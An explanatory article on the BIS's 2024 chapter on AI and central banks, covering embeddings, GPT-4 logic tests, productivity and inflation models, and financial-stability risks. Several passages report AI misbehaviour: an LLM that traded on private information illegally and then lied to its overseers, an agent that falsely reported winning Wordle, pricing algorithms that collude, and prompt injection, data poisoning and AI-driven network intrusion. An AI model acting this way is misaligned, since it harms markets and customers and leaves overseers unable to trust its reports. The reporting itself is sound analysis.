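# The BIS's 2024 chapter on artificial intelligence and central banks

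## What the BIS published and how it described AI

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is an institution in Basel, Switzerland, that central banks own and use as their bank, research centre and meeting place. In 2024 it published *Artificial intelligence and the economy* as Chapter III of its Annual Economic Report. There the BIS argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will change output, jobs, inflation and the stability of the financial system. It urged central banks to follow these changes closely, to use AI in their own work, and to share data, models and experience.

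A central bank issues a country's money and steers its interest rates. Its main task is usually to keep inflation low and steady (price stability). It also protects the payment system and financial stability, which is the ability of banks and markets to keep working under stress. Many central banks supervise commercial banks too. Each of these jobs involves judging the economy from late and incomplete data, which partly explains the BIS's interest in AI as a technology for processing data.

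The BIS can advise central banks but cannot bind them. Its influence comes from research, statistics and meetings. The BIS (2026) calls the Annual Economic Report its "flagship publication" and uses it to set out its views on the challenges facing policymakers. The overview of the 2024 edition, *So far, so good* (2024), ends with a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the member central banks.

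The BIS released the AI chapter early, on 25 June 2024, with a press release headed *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024). The full report followed on 30 June. That day Hyun Song Shin, the BIS's Economic Adviser and Head of Research, presented the chapter to the annual general meeting in Basel in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the economy* (2024).

The BIS argued that central banks need to be both observers and users of AI. As observers, they need to keep ahead of its effects on aggregate supply (what an economy can produce) and aggregate demand (what households, firms and government want to buy), because the balance between the two affects inflation. As users, they need to build AI and new kinds of data into their own analysis. The BIS added that collaboration would reduce the computing infrastructure and staff that central banks need, especially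 smaller ones, and called for a "community of practice" to share knowledge, data and tools.

### How fast was adoption?

The BIS treated AI as urgent in large part because people were adopting it so quickly. It reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in less than a week, and that nearly half of US households had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content from a prompt) in the preceding twelve months. From this it suggested that AI might spread even faster than earlier general-purpose technologies (technologies such as electricity that reach the whole economy and improve other technologies).

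The opening graph illustrates the speed of adoption with a line for ChatGPT that rises faster than those for smartphones, the internet, computers and electric power. The vertical axis reads "% of US households", but according to the technical annex, the ChatGPT line shows the highest number of visits to the website worldwide between November 2022 and April 2023, divided by the number of people worldwide with an internet connection. Someone who opens the site twenty times counts twenty times, so the graph probably overstates ChatGPT's early reach, and the annex doesn't give enough information to work out by how much. The household figure doesn't depend on this proxy and is enough to show that people tried the tools quickly. But raising productivity would require firms to reorganise around the tools, which is a much bigger change than people trying a chatbot once in a year.

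### Words as arrays of numbers

The BIS's account of the technology starts from unstructured data, which is information, such as text, images and speech, that nobody has organised into tables. A computer can do arithmetic on words only if they are represented as arrays of numbers, or vectors. An "embedding" is a rule that assigns a vector to each word.

The chapter's main example is Word2Vec, a method from 2013. A neural network (layers of simple computing units whose connection strengths adjust during training) tries to guess a missing word from the four to eight words on either side of it. It adds up the vectors of those neighbours, makes a prediction, measures the error, and adjusts the vectors slightly to shrink it. After many repetitions over a huge body of text, words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle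 between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the chapter's illustration, which covers 420 words in nine categories, words for animals score high with each other and low with words for cities or sports.

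Directions in this space can also carry meaning. The best-known example is the analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?", which the BIS solves as woman + king − man = queen. In an invented example with two numbers per word, the first for royalty and the second for maleness, king = (5, 2), man = (1, 2), woman = (1, −2) and queen = (4, −2). Then king − man + woman = (5, −2). The cosine between this result and queen is 0.997, against 0.75 for woman and 0.72 for king, so queen is the closest match. The match is approximate, although the chapter writes it with an equals sign. Real embeddings have several hundred numbers per word, and no single number is labelled with a meaning such as "royalty".

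Word2Vec gives each word a single vector, regardless of context. This fails for a word like "bond", which may be a security, a tie between people or a fictional spy. Large language models (LLMs) learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then carry out many tasks described in ordinary language. They use a design called the transformer to account for context. To interpret "bank" in "She sat on the bank of the river", the model forms a query vector for "bank" and a key vector for every word in the text, then computes the dot product of the query with each key. It converts these scores into weights that determine how much each word contributes to the new vector for "bank". Here "river" gets a large weight, as "deposit" and "money" would in a sentence about depositing money. The model runs several such calculations in parallel to capture different relations between words.

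A transformer also attaches a position code to each word. Without these codes, the model could not tell "Inflation causes a rate hike" from "A rate hike causes inflation". Because the codes record word order, the model can process a whole text at once during training instead of word by word, which made much larger models practical.

### Why the BIS saw a pattern finder

Once data has been converted into arrays of numbers, its source hardly matters. For economists, Shin said, this means that a model that learned to guess the next word can use the same technique to guess the next figure in a statistical series. That would help with nowcasting, which means estimating the current state of the economy before official statistics appear. It would also help find a few suspicious payments among millions, which Shin's speech described as the "needle in the haystack". Earlier systems needed specialists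 to build a separate model for each task, whereas an LLM can take on a new task with few or no examples.

Shin warned against "magical thinking" in the same speech. In this view, AI depends on a great deal of data, and no tool can find information in data that nobody has collected. Much of the chapter's advice therefore concerns who owns data, what they cost, and how central banks can share them. The BIS left open whether better pattern recognition could ever produce human-like general intelligence, and argued that the economic effects would be large either way.

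This is a good account of how LLMs learn but a weaker guide to what they can do, since a system trained to predict words may have to acquire other abilities to predict them well. The BIS acknowledged that researchers disagreed about what LLMs can do. Optimists held that words like "reason" and "knowledge" properly apply to LLMs, while sceptics held that a system confined to language lacks the understanding that people gain by acting in the world. The BIS relied on a small experiment by its staff for its own assessment of the near term.

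### The birthday puzzle

In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (January 2024), Perez-Cruz and Shin, the head of research who later presented the chapter, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a logic puzzle that had spread across the internet in 2015. Cheryl names ten possible dates for her birthday. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the birthday but is sure Bernard doesn't either. Bernard replies that he now knows it, and Albert then says he does too.

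| Month in the original | Month in the altered version | Possible days |
|---|---|---|
| May | October | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | January | 17, 18 |
| July | April | 14, 16 |
| August | December | 14, 15, 17 |

The days 18 and 19 each occur once, so Bernard would know the answer at once if Cheryl had told him either. Albert can rule this out only if his month is neither May nor June, which leaves five dates. Bernard can now name the birthday, so his day isn't 14, which fits both July and August. That leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert can then name it too, so the month must be July and the day 16. The solver has to reason about what other people know and what they would have said if the facts had been different.

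Perez-Cruz and Shin gave GPT-4 the original wording three times, clearing its memory in between, and it solved the puzzle every time with fluent explanations. They then changed the months as in the table and renamed the characters Jonnie, John and Jon, which kept the logic the same but made the answer 16 April. In the first run of the altered puzzle, GPT-4 referred to May and June, which no longer appeared, ruled out 19 October but not the other October dates, and answered 17 December. The second run also gave a wrong answer, and the third gave the right date with faulty reasoning. Perez-Cruz and Shin concluded that GPT-4's mastery of the original was superficial and came from familiarity with the wording.

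If the wording made no difference and the four correct answers fell at random among the six runs, all three runs of the original would be correct one time in five. Counting the lucky third run as a failure lowers this to one in twenty. The new names could also have affected the results, because Jonnie, John and Jon are easier to mix up than Cheryl, Albert and Bernard. The *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"* explains that Perez-Cruz and Shin did not try asking the model to work step by step, a prompt that often improves such answers, because they wanted to know whether the model was reliable without it. That is a reasonable thing for a central bank to test, but it doesn't settle whether the model can reason at all.

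Chan (2024), in *Understanding Logical Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise that August on a larger scale, with ten variants for each kind of change and three trials of each. GPT-4 coped well with new names, months and days, so the particular failure that Perez-Cruz and Shin had found did not last the year. A deeper failure remained, because GPT-4 got none right when Chan changed the pattern of the dates so that the puzzle needed a different route to the solution. On a less famous version of the puzzle, it solved a third of the variants with a changed pattern. Chan tentatively suggested that GPT-4 could reason to some degree but tended to recite when a question looked like a famous one.

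The chapter came out between these two studies. It described the puzzle result and concluded that AI could perform tasks of moderate difficulty but was "not yet able to perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment". It also warned that LLMs state falsehoods with confidence because they are trained to produce likely words, which need not be true.

### How that view has aged

This judgment was about the models of early 2024, and on logical reasoning it is now out of date. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, a smooth flow with a smooth outside force can develop a singularity in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026),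 up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that this check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. Two mathematicians who had been working on closely related problems dispute the credit, but this does not affect the proof's validity.

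Results like this do not mean that every model reasons well about everything. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, March 2026) tested nine models on 1,400 puzzles of the same family as Cheryl's birthday. In each puzzle, ten people have a hidden status, such as a place in a gymnastics final, and must work out their own from what they see and what the others announce. Most models did well when each person could see everyone else, and they did about as well on new stories as on textbook classics, a robustness that GPT-4 had lacked. When each person saw only a random selection of the others, accuracy fell sharply for every model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger systems, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

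The other half of the BIS's phrase, "judgment", is harder to settle. By February 2025, Perez-Cruz and Shin had moved on from logic puzzles. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* (2025), they expected AI to pass hard, well-defined tests "much sooner than most people anticipate", and instead examined whether AI agents notice their own mistakes. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude, playing the word game Wordle on a computer, solved 17 of 63 puzzles and often reported that it had won when it had not. OpenAI's o1 solved 50 of the 63 from screenshots. In seven of its thirteen failures, it attributed its errors to the feedback when it had in fact misread the colours.

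Those models are now old too, but the distinction behind the test still matters for central banks. A mathematician can check a proof with Lean, but a committee that sets interest rates has no equivalent tool. It has to notice which data are missing, decide when an old model no longer fits, and wait a year or more to see whether it chose well. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about its ability in monetary policy than about its ability to do work that people can check quickly, which includes much of the work in an ordinary economy. The BIS tied AI's long-run economic impact to whether it would master deep logical reasoning, so forecasts based on AI's 2024 limits probably understate the range of jobs it can affect.

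## How AI could change output, jobs and inflation

The BIS started its economic argument with individual workers. If AI lets people produce more in an hour, the economy can supply more, but higher incomes and new investment also add to spending. Inflation then depends on whether supply or demand grows faster.

### What the worker studies measured

The BIS cited a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant made customer support agents 14% more productive. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, college-educated professionals who used ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. These effects are large, but both studies covered work that consists mostly of producing text, where a language model should help most.

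The BIS also ran a study with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, which introduced CodeFuse, an LLM that helps programmers write code, in September 2023. During a six-week trial, only a selected group could use it. The researchers compared this group with programmers of similar productivity and experience who had no access, from six weeks before the introduction to eight weeks after. They subtracted the second group's change in output from the first group's to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a company-wide deadline. Access to CodeFuse raised the number of lines of code by 55%. CodeFuse wrote about a third of the extra lines, and the BIS thought programmers probably wrote the rest in the time they saved.

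Only junior programmers, those with up to a year of experience, became more productive. In a keynote talk, Gambacorta, who co-wrote the study, considered whether seniors used CodeFuse less or found it less helpful. Seniors made fewer requests but accepted about the same share of suggestions, so the BIS concluded that they gained little because they used it little. The acceptance rate doesn't quite show this, because seniors may ask only when they expect a good answer. CodeFuse could then be useless for most of their work and still have a normal acceptance rate.

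Lines of code are also a poor measure of a programmer's value. Good programmers often improve software by deleting code, and colleagues must later check and maintain every extra line. Eight weeks is too short to see that extra work. The study is decent evidence that juniors wrote much more code with CodeFuse, but it only weakly supports the claim that Ant Group got 55% more useful software from them.

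The BIS's most striking figure was that software developers using GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, could code "more than twice as many projects per week". Its references lead to a web article by Nielsen and a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues about chatbots. *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief by BIS economists, cites "Peng et al (2023)" in the text but lists the 2024 chatbot paper at the end, which suggests a mix-up between two papers with Peng as first author. The figure probably comes from the 2023 paper, an experiment in which programmers built a small web server and those with Copilot took about 56% less time. At that speed, they could complete about 2.3 times as many such tasks in the same time, which would explain "more than twice as many". But the experiment timed a single task, not a week's work.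 A programmer's week also includes meetings and work on large existing systems, where the saving could be much smaller.

### From tasks to the whole economy

The BIS cited forecasts that AI would add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per employee) over a decade. Compounded, that would make output per employee 5% to 16% higher after ten years than without AI. The BIS also noted a lower but still positive estimate by Acemoglu, an economist at MIT.

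Forecast gains for the whole economy are much smaller than the gains on single tasks because AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, if AI made a tenth of the economy's work 30% more productive, total output would rise by about 3%, and adoption might spread that gain over many years. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of that year's Annual Economic Report, found time savings of 20% to 50% in many task studies but aggregate estimates of less than 1%. The median estimate collected in *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026, BIS Bulletin 130) was about 0.5 percentage points a year. That figure is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it leaves out the gain from giving workers more equipment. All these forecasts depend on guesses about which tasks AI can do, and the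 older guesses are probably too low.

### Who gains work and who loses it

Higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on how much sales grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that output per worker rises by 10%. The firm needs about 5% more workers if lower prices lift sales by 15%, but about 4% fewer if sales rise by only 6%. The BIS expected demand for labour to rise across the board if AI improved all industries to a similar extent, and to rise further if AI created new kinds of work. It also said AI could displace workers by making tasks such as summarising documents, processing claims and answering routine emails obsolete. It did not estimate the net result of these three effects.

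In a survey of 893 Americans that the BIS conducted with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, men and people with more education or higher incomes were more likely to think that generative AI would make them more productive. The worker studies, in which the least experienced gained most, don't necessarily contradict this, because they compared people in the same job, while the survey covered people in different jobs. AI could narrow the gap between new and experienced programmers while widening the gap between programmers and cleaners. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, expected AI to increase inequality less than earlier automation had, but to widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour. That matters for inflation too, because owners of capital tend to spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do.

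### A model with two paths for inflation

To work out what all this does to prices, the BIS relied on a working paper by four of its economists. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, started from an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. Survey respondents had judged whether each of ten AI applications was relevant to each of 52 workplace abilities, which gave scores between 0 and 1. The exposure of an industry is then

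$$E = \sum_{o} s_o \sum_{a} w_{oa} \sum_{k=1}^{10} x_{ak}$$

Here $x_{ak}$ is the score linking ability $a$ to application $k$, $w_{oa}$ is the weight of that ability in occupation $o$, and $s_o$ is the occupation's share of the industry's jobs. Finance and insurance rank near the top, and agriculture ranks near the bottom. A high score means AI is relevant to the work, whether it would help the worker or replace them.

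Aldasoro and colleagues assumed that AI speeds up productivity growth for ten years and used the index to divide the gain among industries. They put this into a model of the US economy in which industries buy from each other, so a gain in one lowers costs in others. In the model, an industry's own exposure to AI had little to do with how much its output grew in the long run. Its customers' purchases and its suppliers' prices mattered more. The industries whose output grew most also had the largest falls in prices and hours worked.

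The model's central bank sets interest rates by a Taylor-type rule, a formula that responds to inflation and output. In Rees's *Model Notes*, which describe the earlier model behind the working paper, the rule (without its random term) is

$$r_t = \rho\, r_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\left(\phi_\pi \pi_t + \phi_y y_t\right)$$

The policy rate $r_t$, inflation over the past year $\pi_t$ and output $y_t$ are all deviations from their long-run levels. The numbers $\phi_\pi$ and $\phi_y$ set how strongly the bank reacts to inflation and output. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more slowly the bank changes the policy rate.

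The path of inflation depends on whether households and firms anticipate the later gains and act on them now. The table uses invented numbers. In it, inflation changes by half the gap between demand and supply, and the central bank moves its rate by 1.5 times the change in inflation, with no smoothing and no response to output.

| Change since AI's introduction | Supply (%) | Demand (%) | Inflation (points) | Policy rate (points) |
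|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anticipation, year 1 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| No anticipation, year 8 | +8.0 | +8.2 | +0.1 | +0.15 |
| Full anticipation, year 1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +0.45 |
| Full anticipation, year 8 | +8.0 | +8.2 | +0.1 | +0.15 |

If households do not anticipate the gains from AI, they raise their spending only modestly at first, so supply outpaces demand and inflation falls. Demand catches up as incomes rise and firms invest. The policy rate first falls and then climbs above its starting level. If households fully anticipate the gains, they spend some of their future income before the economy can produce the extra goods, so inflation rises at once. Investment picks up slowly because households consume more of what the economy produces. The long-run outcome is the same in both cases.

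Some of the later inflation may come from the rule in Rees's notes, which pulls the policy rate towards a fixed long-run level. Faster growth usually raises the neutral interest rate, the rate at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, so the central bank could set its rate too low. Economists at the Chicago Fed, one of the regional banks of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), also considered a rule that tracks the neutral rate. Under that rule, the policy rate rises when people anticipate the productivity gains, because they want to spend early. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* shows that if the Fed held its rate constant while optimism spread, inflation would jump by much more than if it responded, and would stay above target even after the productivity gains arrived.

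### Job searches and online prices

The BIS thought that a skills mismatch could prolong the disinflationary phase. A displaced claims processor may lack the training for the jobs that AI creates, and will spend less while looking for work. This is plausible but covers only demand. The mismatch also reduces what the economy can produce, because firms cannot use some workers, and firms may bid up wages for the few people with the right skills. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) described the resulting dilemma: rate cuts can help workers move to new jobs but do little for people whose skills no longer match any.

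AI could also change how fast prices move. The BIS cited a 2019 study by Cavallo on large online retailers, whose pricing algorithms change prices more often and keep them more uniform across locations. When fuel costs or exchange rates shift, these retailers adjust quickly. In Rees's model, a fraction $\theta$ of firms cannot freely reset their prices in a given quarter, and the immediate effect of costs on inflation is proportional to

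$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-\beta\theta)}{\theta}$$

where $\beta$, just below 1, is the weight that people put on the next quarter. With illustrative values of 0.99 for $\beta$ and 0.75 for $\theta$, firms reset their prices once a year on average and the expression equals 0.09. If they reset twice a year, $\theta$ is 0.5 and the expression is 0.51, almost six times as large. Faster repricing would therefore strengthen price falls as well as price rises. Cavallo's evidence predates generative AI, and the BIS presented the wider effect on inflation as something to investigate.

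### Why the BIS expected inflation to fall first

The BIS judged early disinflation more likely because earlier general-purpose technologies had lowered inflation at first. The usual example is the internet boom of the 1990s. The Gulf Times' *The Fed is fixated on AI* recounts that Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, argued for keeping rates down because he expected innovation to let the economy grow faster without inflation.

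A few past episodes are a weak basis for a forecast, and an important difference between the 1990s and the 2020s is that computers were rapidly getting cheaper in the 1990s. By contrast, Aldasoro and colleagues report in the 2026 bulletin that US export prices for goods with high AI content have risen markedly over two years, while those of other goods have fallen or barely changed.

In the introduction to their working paper, Aldasoro and colleagues also expected AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier information technology had, partly because it "does not require the deployment of new hardware". That assumption has held up poorly. An office worker can open a chatbot without new hardware, but somebody has to build the data centre that runs it. The paper's summary says that firms need to make substantial investments to take full advantage of AI, which fits the later evidence better.

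The model also covers only two cases, one in which households and firms both foresee the gains from AI and one in which neither does. In reality, technology companies and their investors invested heavily in AI, while the average household had little reason to plan around it. Investment therefore surged at the start, whereas in the model it picks up slowly when both groups foresee the gains. Rising share prices then gave households that own shares a reason to spend more, even if they had no view about AI. AI firms' share of US stock market value rose from 24% to 40% between 2022 and 2025.

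### Demand came first

In the 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that AI could push inflation up before productivity gains bring it down, the reverse of the order the BIS had thought more likely in 2024. They described AI's effects on demand as already "large and observable" and its effects on supply as uncertain in size and timing.

Global AI investment runs at about $500 billion a year, and the industry expects $3–4 trillion by 2030. Spending on data centres and factories for IT equipment has reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States and more than 1% in Australia. By some estimates that the BIS cites, AI investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. But much of the equipment came from Asia, so some of the extra demand went to producers there. Firms increasingly borrow to pay for this investment, which adds financial risks.

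In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) estimated that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, with the effect rising recently. Abo-Zaid's index of AI combines patents, capital services, investment and data-centre activity, so it probably measures the building of AI better than its use. Most of the period also came before generative AI. Even if the estimate is right, the effect is small compared with other shocks. According to the BIS, global inflation rose by half a percentage point in the months after the war in Iran began in February 2026.

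There are also signs that AI is affecting supply. US industries with more exposure to AI have had faster productivity growth. The asset manager State Street cites a 2026 study by Aldasoro and colleagues of more than 12,000 EU and US firms, which found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4% without reducing employment. This was a one-off rise among adopters, and the firms that gained were mostly medium-sized or large ones that also invested in software, data and training. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* (2026) says that productivity growth in the US economy as a whole has largely recovered, but that AI's part in this is unclear.

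So far, the investment boom has raised demand more than supply. A data centre adds to demand while it is being built, and to supply only once firms use it to produce more. The supply effect could grow quickly as more capable models spread, so the effects so far are little guide to which will be larger in the end.

The evidence on jobs is less clear. Aldasoro and colleagues report in the bulletin that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the US sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. They measured exposure by the share of data scientists among a sector's workers, but sectors with many data scientists also differ from others in other ways, such as how much they hired during the pandemic. Unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points in countries that score high on an index of readiness for AI and stayed flat in the rest,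 but richer countries tend to score higher, so the rise may have other causes. The displacement that the BIS warned of in 2024 has not yet happened on a large scale.

### Harder signals for central banks

Strong growth normally comes with falling unemployment, and the two together are a sign that the economy may be overheating. But AI investment can lift growth while automation weakens hiring. If a central bank mistakes this growth for a lasting rise in supply, it may keep rates too low and let inflation build. If it mistakes a real rise in supply for overheating, it may keep rates too high and cause needless job losses. Aldasoro and colleagues recommended moving gradually as data arrive, which limits the damage from either mistake but also delays the response if AI's effects come fast.

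The long-run effects are even more uncertain. In a box on AI and long-term growth, the BIS set out four scenarios, using a model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks and workers spend more of their income than owners of capital do. In the first, US-style trend growth of 2% a year continues and the neutral interest rate does not change. The neutral rate rises in the second, where AI raises growth by a fixed amount, and in the third, where AI improves itself, growth keeps accelerating and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

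In the remaining scenario, which the BIS called a "demand bottleneck", displaced workers have less to spend. As automation shifts income to owners of capital, firms expect weaker sales and stop investing in further automation. Growth and the neutral rate rise, then drop below their old trends. Inflation pressure follows the neutral rate, so a boom that begins with rising prices could end with too little demand.

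The BIS considered accelerating growth possible but not yet happening. One of its conditions was that AI can create new knowledge, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed that this now holds in mathematics. But if the economy still needs people for some essential tasks, the slowest of those tasks can hold back everything else, and faster mathematics does not speed up work such as building power stations.

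Central banks will have to tell these scenarios apart as they happen. Money and Banking's *Productivity and employment* suggests watching the share of working hours in which people use AI and AI's share of electricity consumption, because both differ sharply between its own scenarios for 2030. But these measures track how much people use AI, and heavy use can come with small gains. Tracking how many workers move between jobs, unemployment and retirement can also help central banks distinguish a temporary shortage of demand, which lower interest rates can fix, from a lasting change in the unemployment rate that the economy can sustain.

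## How AI could make finance more fragile

Finance depends on data and on mentally demanding work, so the BIS expected AI to bring more opportunities and more risks to it than to most industries. It cited surveys in which about 70% of financial firms used AI for tasks such as predicting cash flows, refining credit scores and detecting fraud. Much of the gain comes from cheaper paperwork and customer service. Insurers can use AI to assess damage from photographs and to summarise the calls and medical records behind a claim. Asset managers can represent each asset as a vector, as Word2Vec does with words, to capture traits that standard data don't show, such as a firm's quality. Cheaper checks for money laundering could also bring banks back to cross-border payment routes they have abandoned.

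### The borrowers whom credit scores miss

In lending, the BIS highlighted "invisible primes", reliable borrowers with poor credit scores. A standard score is a poor guide to someone who has never had a loan. An AI model can also use rent and phone bills, bank transactions, education or shopping habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 applicants have the same low score, 20 of them would default, and a bank loses money if more than 10% do. The bank rejects them all. If the extra data let it split them into two groups of 50, with 3 defaults in one and 17 in the other, it could lend to the safer group at a default rate of 6%.

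Some people who used to get loans will also lose out when a model sorts borrowers more accurately, because it will classify them as bad risks. Data on schooling or shopping can reveal traits such as race, which the law often forbids lenders to consider. AI models can also reproduce discrimination in the data they learn from. Because nobody can easily trace how a large model reached its answer, rejected applicants may never find out why they were turned down.

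The BIS's survey with the New York Fed also found that Americans trusted generative AI less than services run by people, especially in banking and public policy. They trusted it even less when a big technology company provided it, partly because they feared data breaches and abuse. The survey measures people's fears rather than how often AI discriminates, and the BIS's discussion of finance gives no other data on the risks. Discrimination would harm the people it shuts out and expose banks to lawsuits, but is unlikely to cause a financial crisis.

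### Cyber attacks

Criminals have long used phishing emails to trick bank staff into giving up their passwords. Generative AI makes these messages more convincing and can imitate a colleague's writing style or voice. Attackers can also target the AI itself. In prompt injection, they craft an input that makes a model behave in ways its owner did not intend. In data poisoning, they tamper with the training data so that, for example, a filter learns to let phishing emails through. The BIS's 2024 chapter explains these methods with examples but gives no figures for attacks or losses.

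The evidence is now much stronger. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin from July, discussed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws and that Anthropic released only to selected partners. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on expert-level tasks that required breaking into a system through a planted flaw, and it succeeded 68.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4% a few weeks later. Both models also took over an entire simulated company network in some attempts. Stronger models have since replaced them.

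Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack costs $5,000–10,000 in computing with Mythos Preview, and as little as $50–100 with the cheapest models. The lower figure understates the cost of a successful attack, because weaker models fail more often. At $100 a try, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts costs $10,000 per success. That is still very little compared with what a criminal could steal from a bank.

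Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. But an attacker needs only one way in, so a bank has to protect every system all the time. Firms also probably search too little for flaws in widely used software, because a firm that finds one pays for the whole search while every other user shares the benefit.

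Reports of new critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day in spring 2026. Many of the people who find flaws are trying to fix them, so the rise doesn't show that attacks doubled. Reported data breaches also jumped, but that was in 2025, before Mythos came out. The tests are good evidence of what AI can do to a computer network, but there is much less evidence of how much damage it has done to banks.

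Regulators have issued warnings without waiting for that evidence. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey warned the G20 countries that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey asked firms to prepare for failures at several institutions at once. The ESRB (2026), the EU's watchdog for risks to the whole financial system, noted that rules requiring banks to test changes to their systems help to keep those systems stable but can also delay urgent defences.

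### Why so few companies supply the models

The BIS attributed the small number of AI suppliers to "data gravity". Building data storage, hiring specialists and refining algorithms is expensive at first, but adding more data afterwards costs almost nothing. A company with more data can build better tools, which attract more users, who generate more data. Banks then depend on the same few outside suppliers, so a failure or cyber attack at one can affect many banks at once.

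Suppose that each of ten banks relies on a system that fails on one day in a hundred. If each bank has its own supplier and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in $10^{20}$. If they share a supplier, it is one in a hundred. Each bank's system fails equally often in both cases, so a bank that looks only at its own record has little reason to avoid the popular supplier, even though its choice makes the whole financial system more fragile.

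The case for this risk is mostly theoretical, although few companies do make the most capable models. Data gravity may not be the main reason. OpenAI matched Mythos within weeks, which suggests that the leader's advantage does not simply keep growing, and the cost of computing power may matter more than data. Banks can also run open models, which are usually less capable, on their own computers.

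Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) examined the problem for the European Central Bank (ECB) in November. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that banks and asset managers can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because they rely on the same model and cloud companies. They can also be exposed through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing.

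The study reports that about 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. It also reports that automation accounted for 39% of task-related interactions on Anthropic's Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% in January. These figures show that companies are using AI more and that users are handing over more of the work, but not how many banks would stop working if one supplier failed. The study recommends collecting better data on AI use, which supervisors would need to work that out.

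### When everyone sells at once

Shared models could also lead investors to make the same decisions. If many funds use similar algorithms trained on similar data, bad news may make them all sell at once (herding). This can start a fire sale, in which falling prices force other investors to sell to repay loans or stay within their risk limits, and prices fall further. The BIS warned that AI could make such episodes worse because it can act without human approval and much faster than people can. The chapter did not present data showing that AI had increased herding.

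Collusion harms customers but doesn't necessarily make markets unstable. Two pricing algorithms may learn that undercutting each other starts a price war, and settle on high prices even though nobody told them to. The BIS noted that this could break rules against market manipulation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI will break financial rules without being told to. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, cite a study in which researchers told an LLM to maximise profits and obey securities law. When given private information, the model traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers. The study shows that telling a model to follow a rule isn't a sufficient safeguard, but it doesn't show how often models would behave this way in real trading.

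### Why AI cannot predict crises by itself

Many of these risks would be easier to manage if AI could warn of crises in time. The BIS doubted that AI could do this alone, because crises are rare and each one is different. A bank can use millions of examples to train a system to detect card fraud, but a country may have only one or two banking crises in a lifetime.

Even a good alarm would often be wrong. Suppose a country has 5 crises in 100 years, and the alarm catches 4 of them but also goes off in 12 of the 95 calm years. Only 4 of its 16 warnings would be correct. A real system would probably do worse, because the next crisis may not resemble earlier ones.

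The BIS therefore wanted AI to search large datasets for known warning signs, and supervisors to use economic reasoning to decide which signs mattered. Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Uthemann of the Bank of Canada agree that AI cannot foresee the worst crises. They argue that supervisors close the gaps that caused the last crisis, so the next one starts somewhere nobody is monitoring. Some of the data that would have revealed the 2008 crisis did not exist, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the rest.

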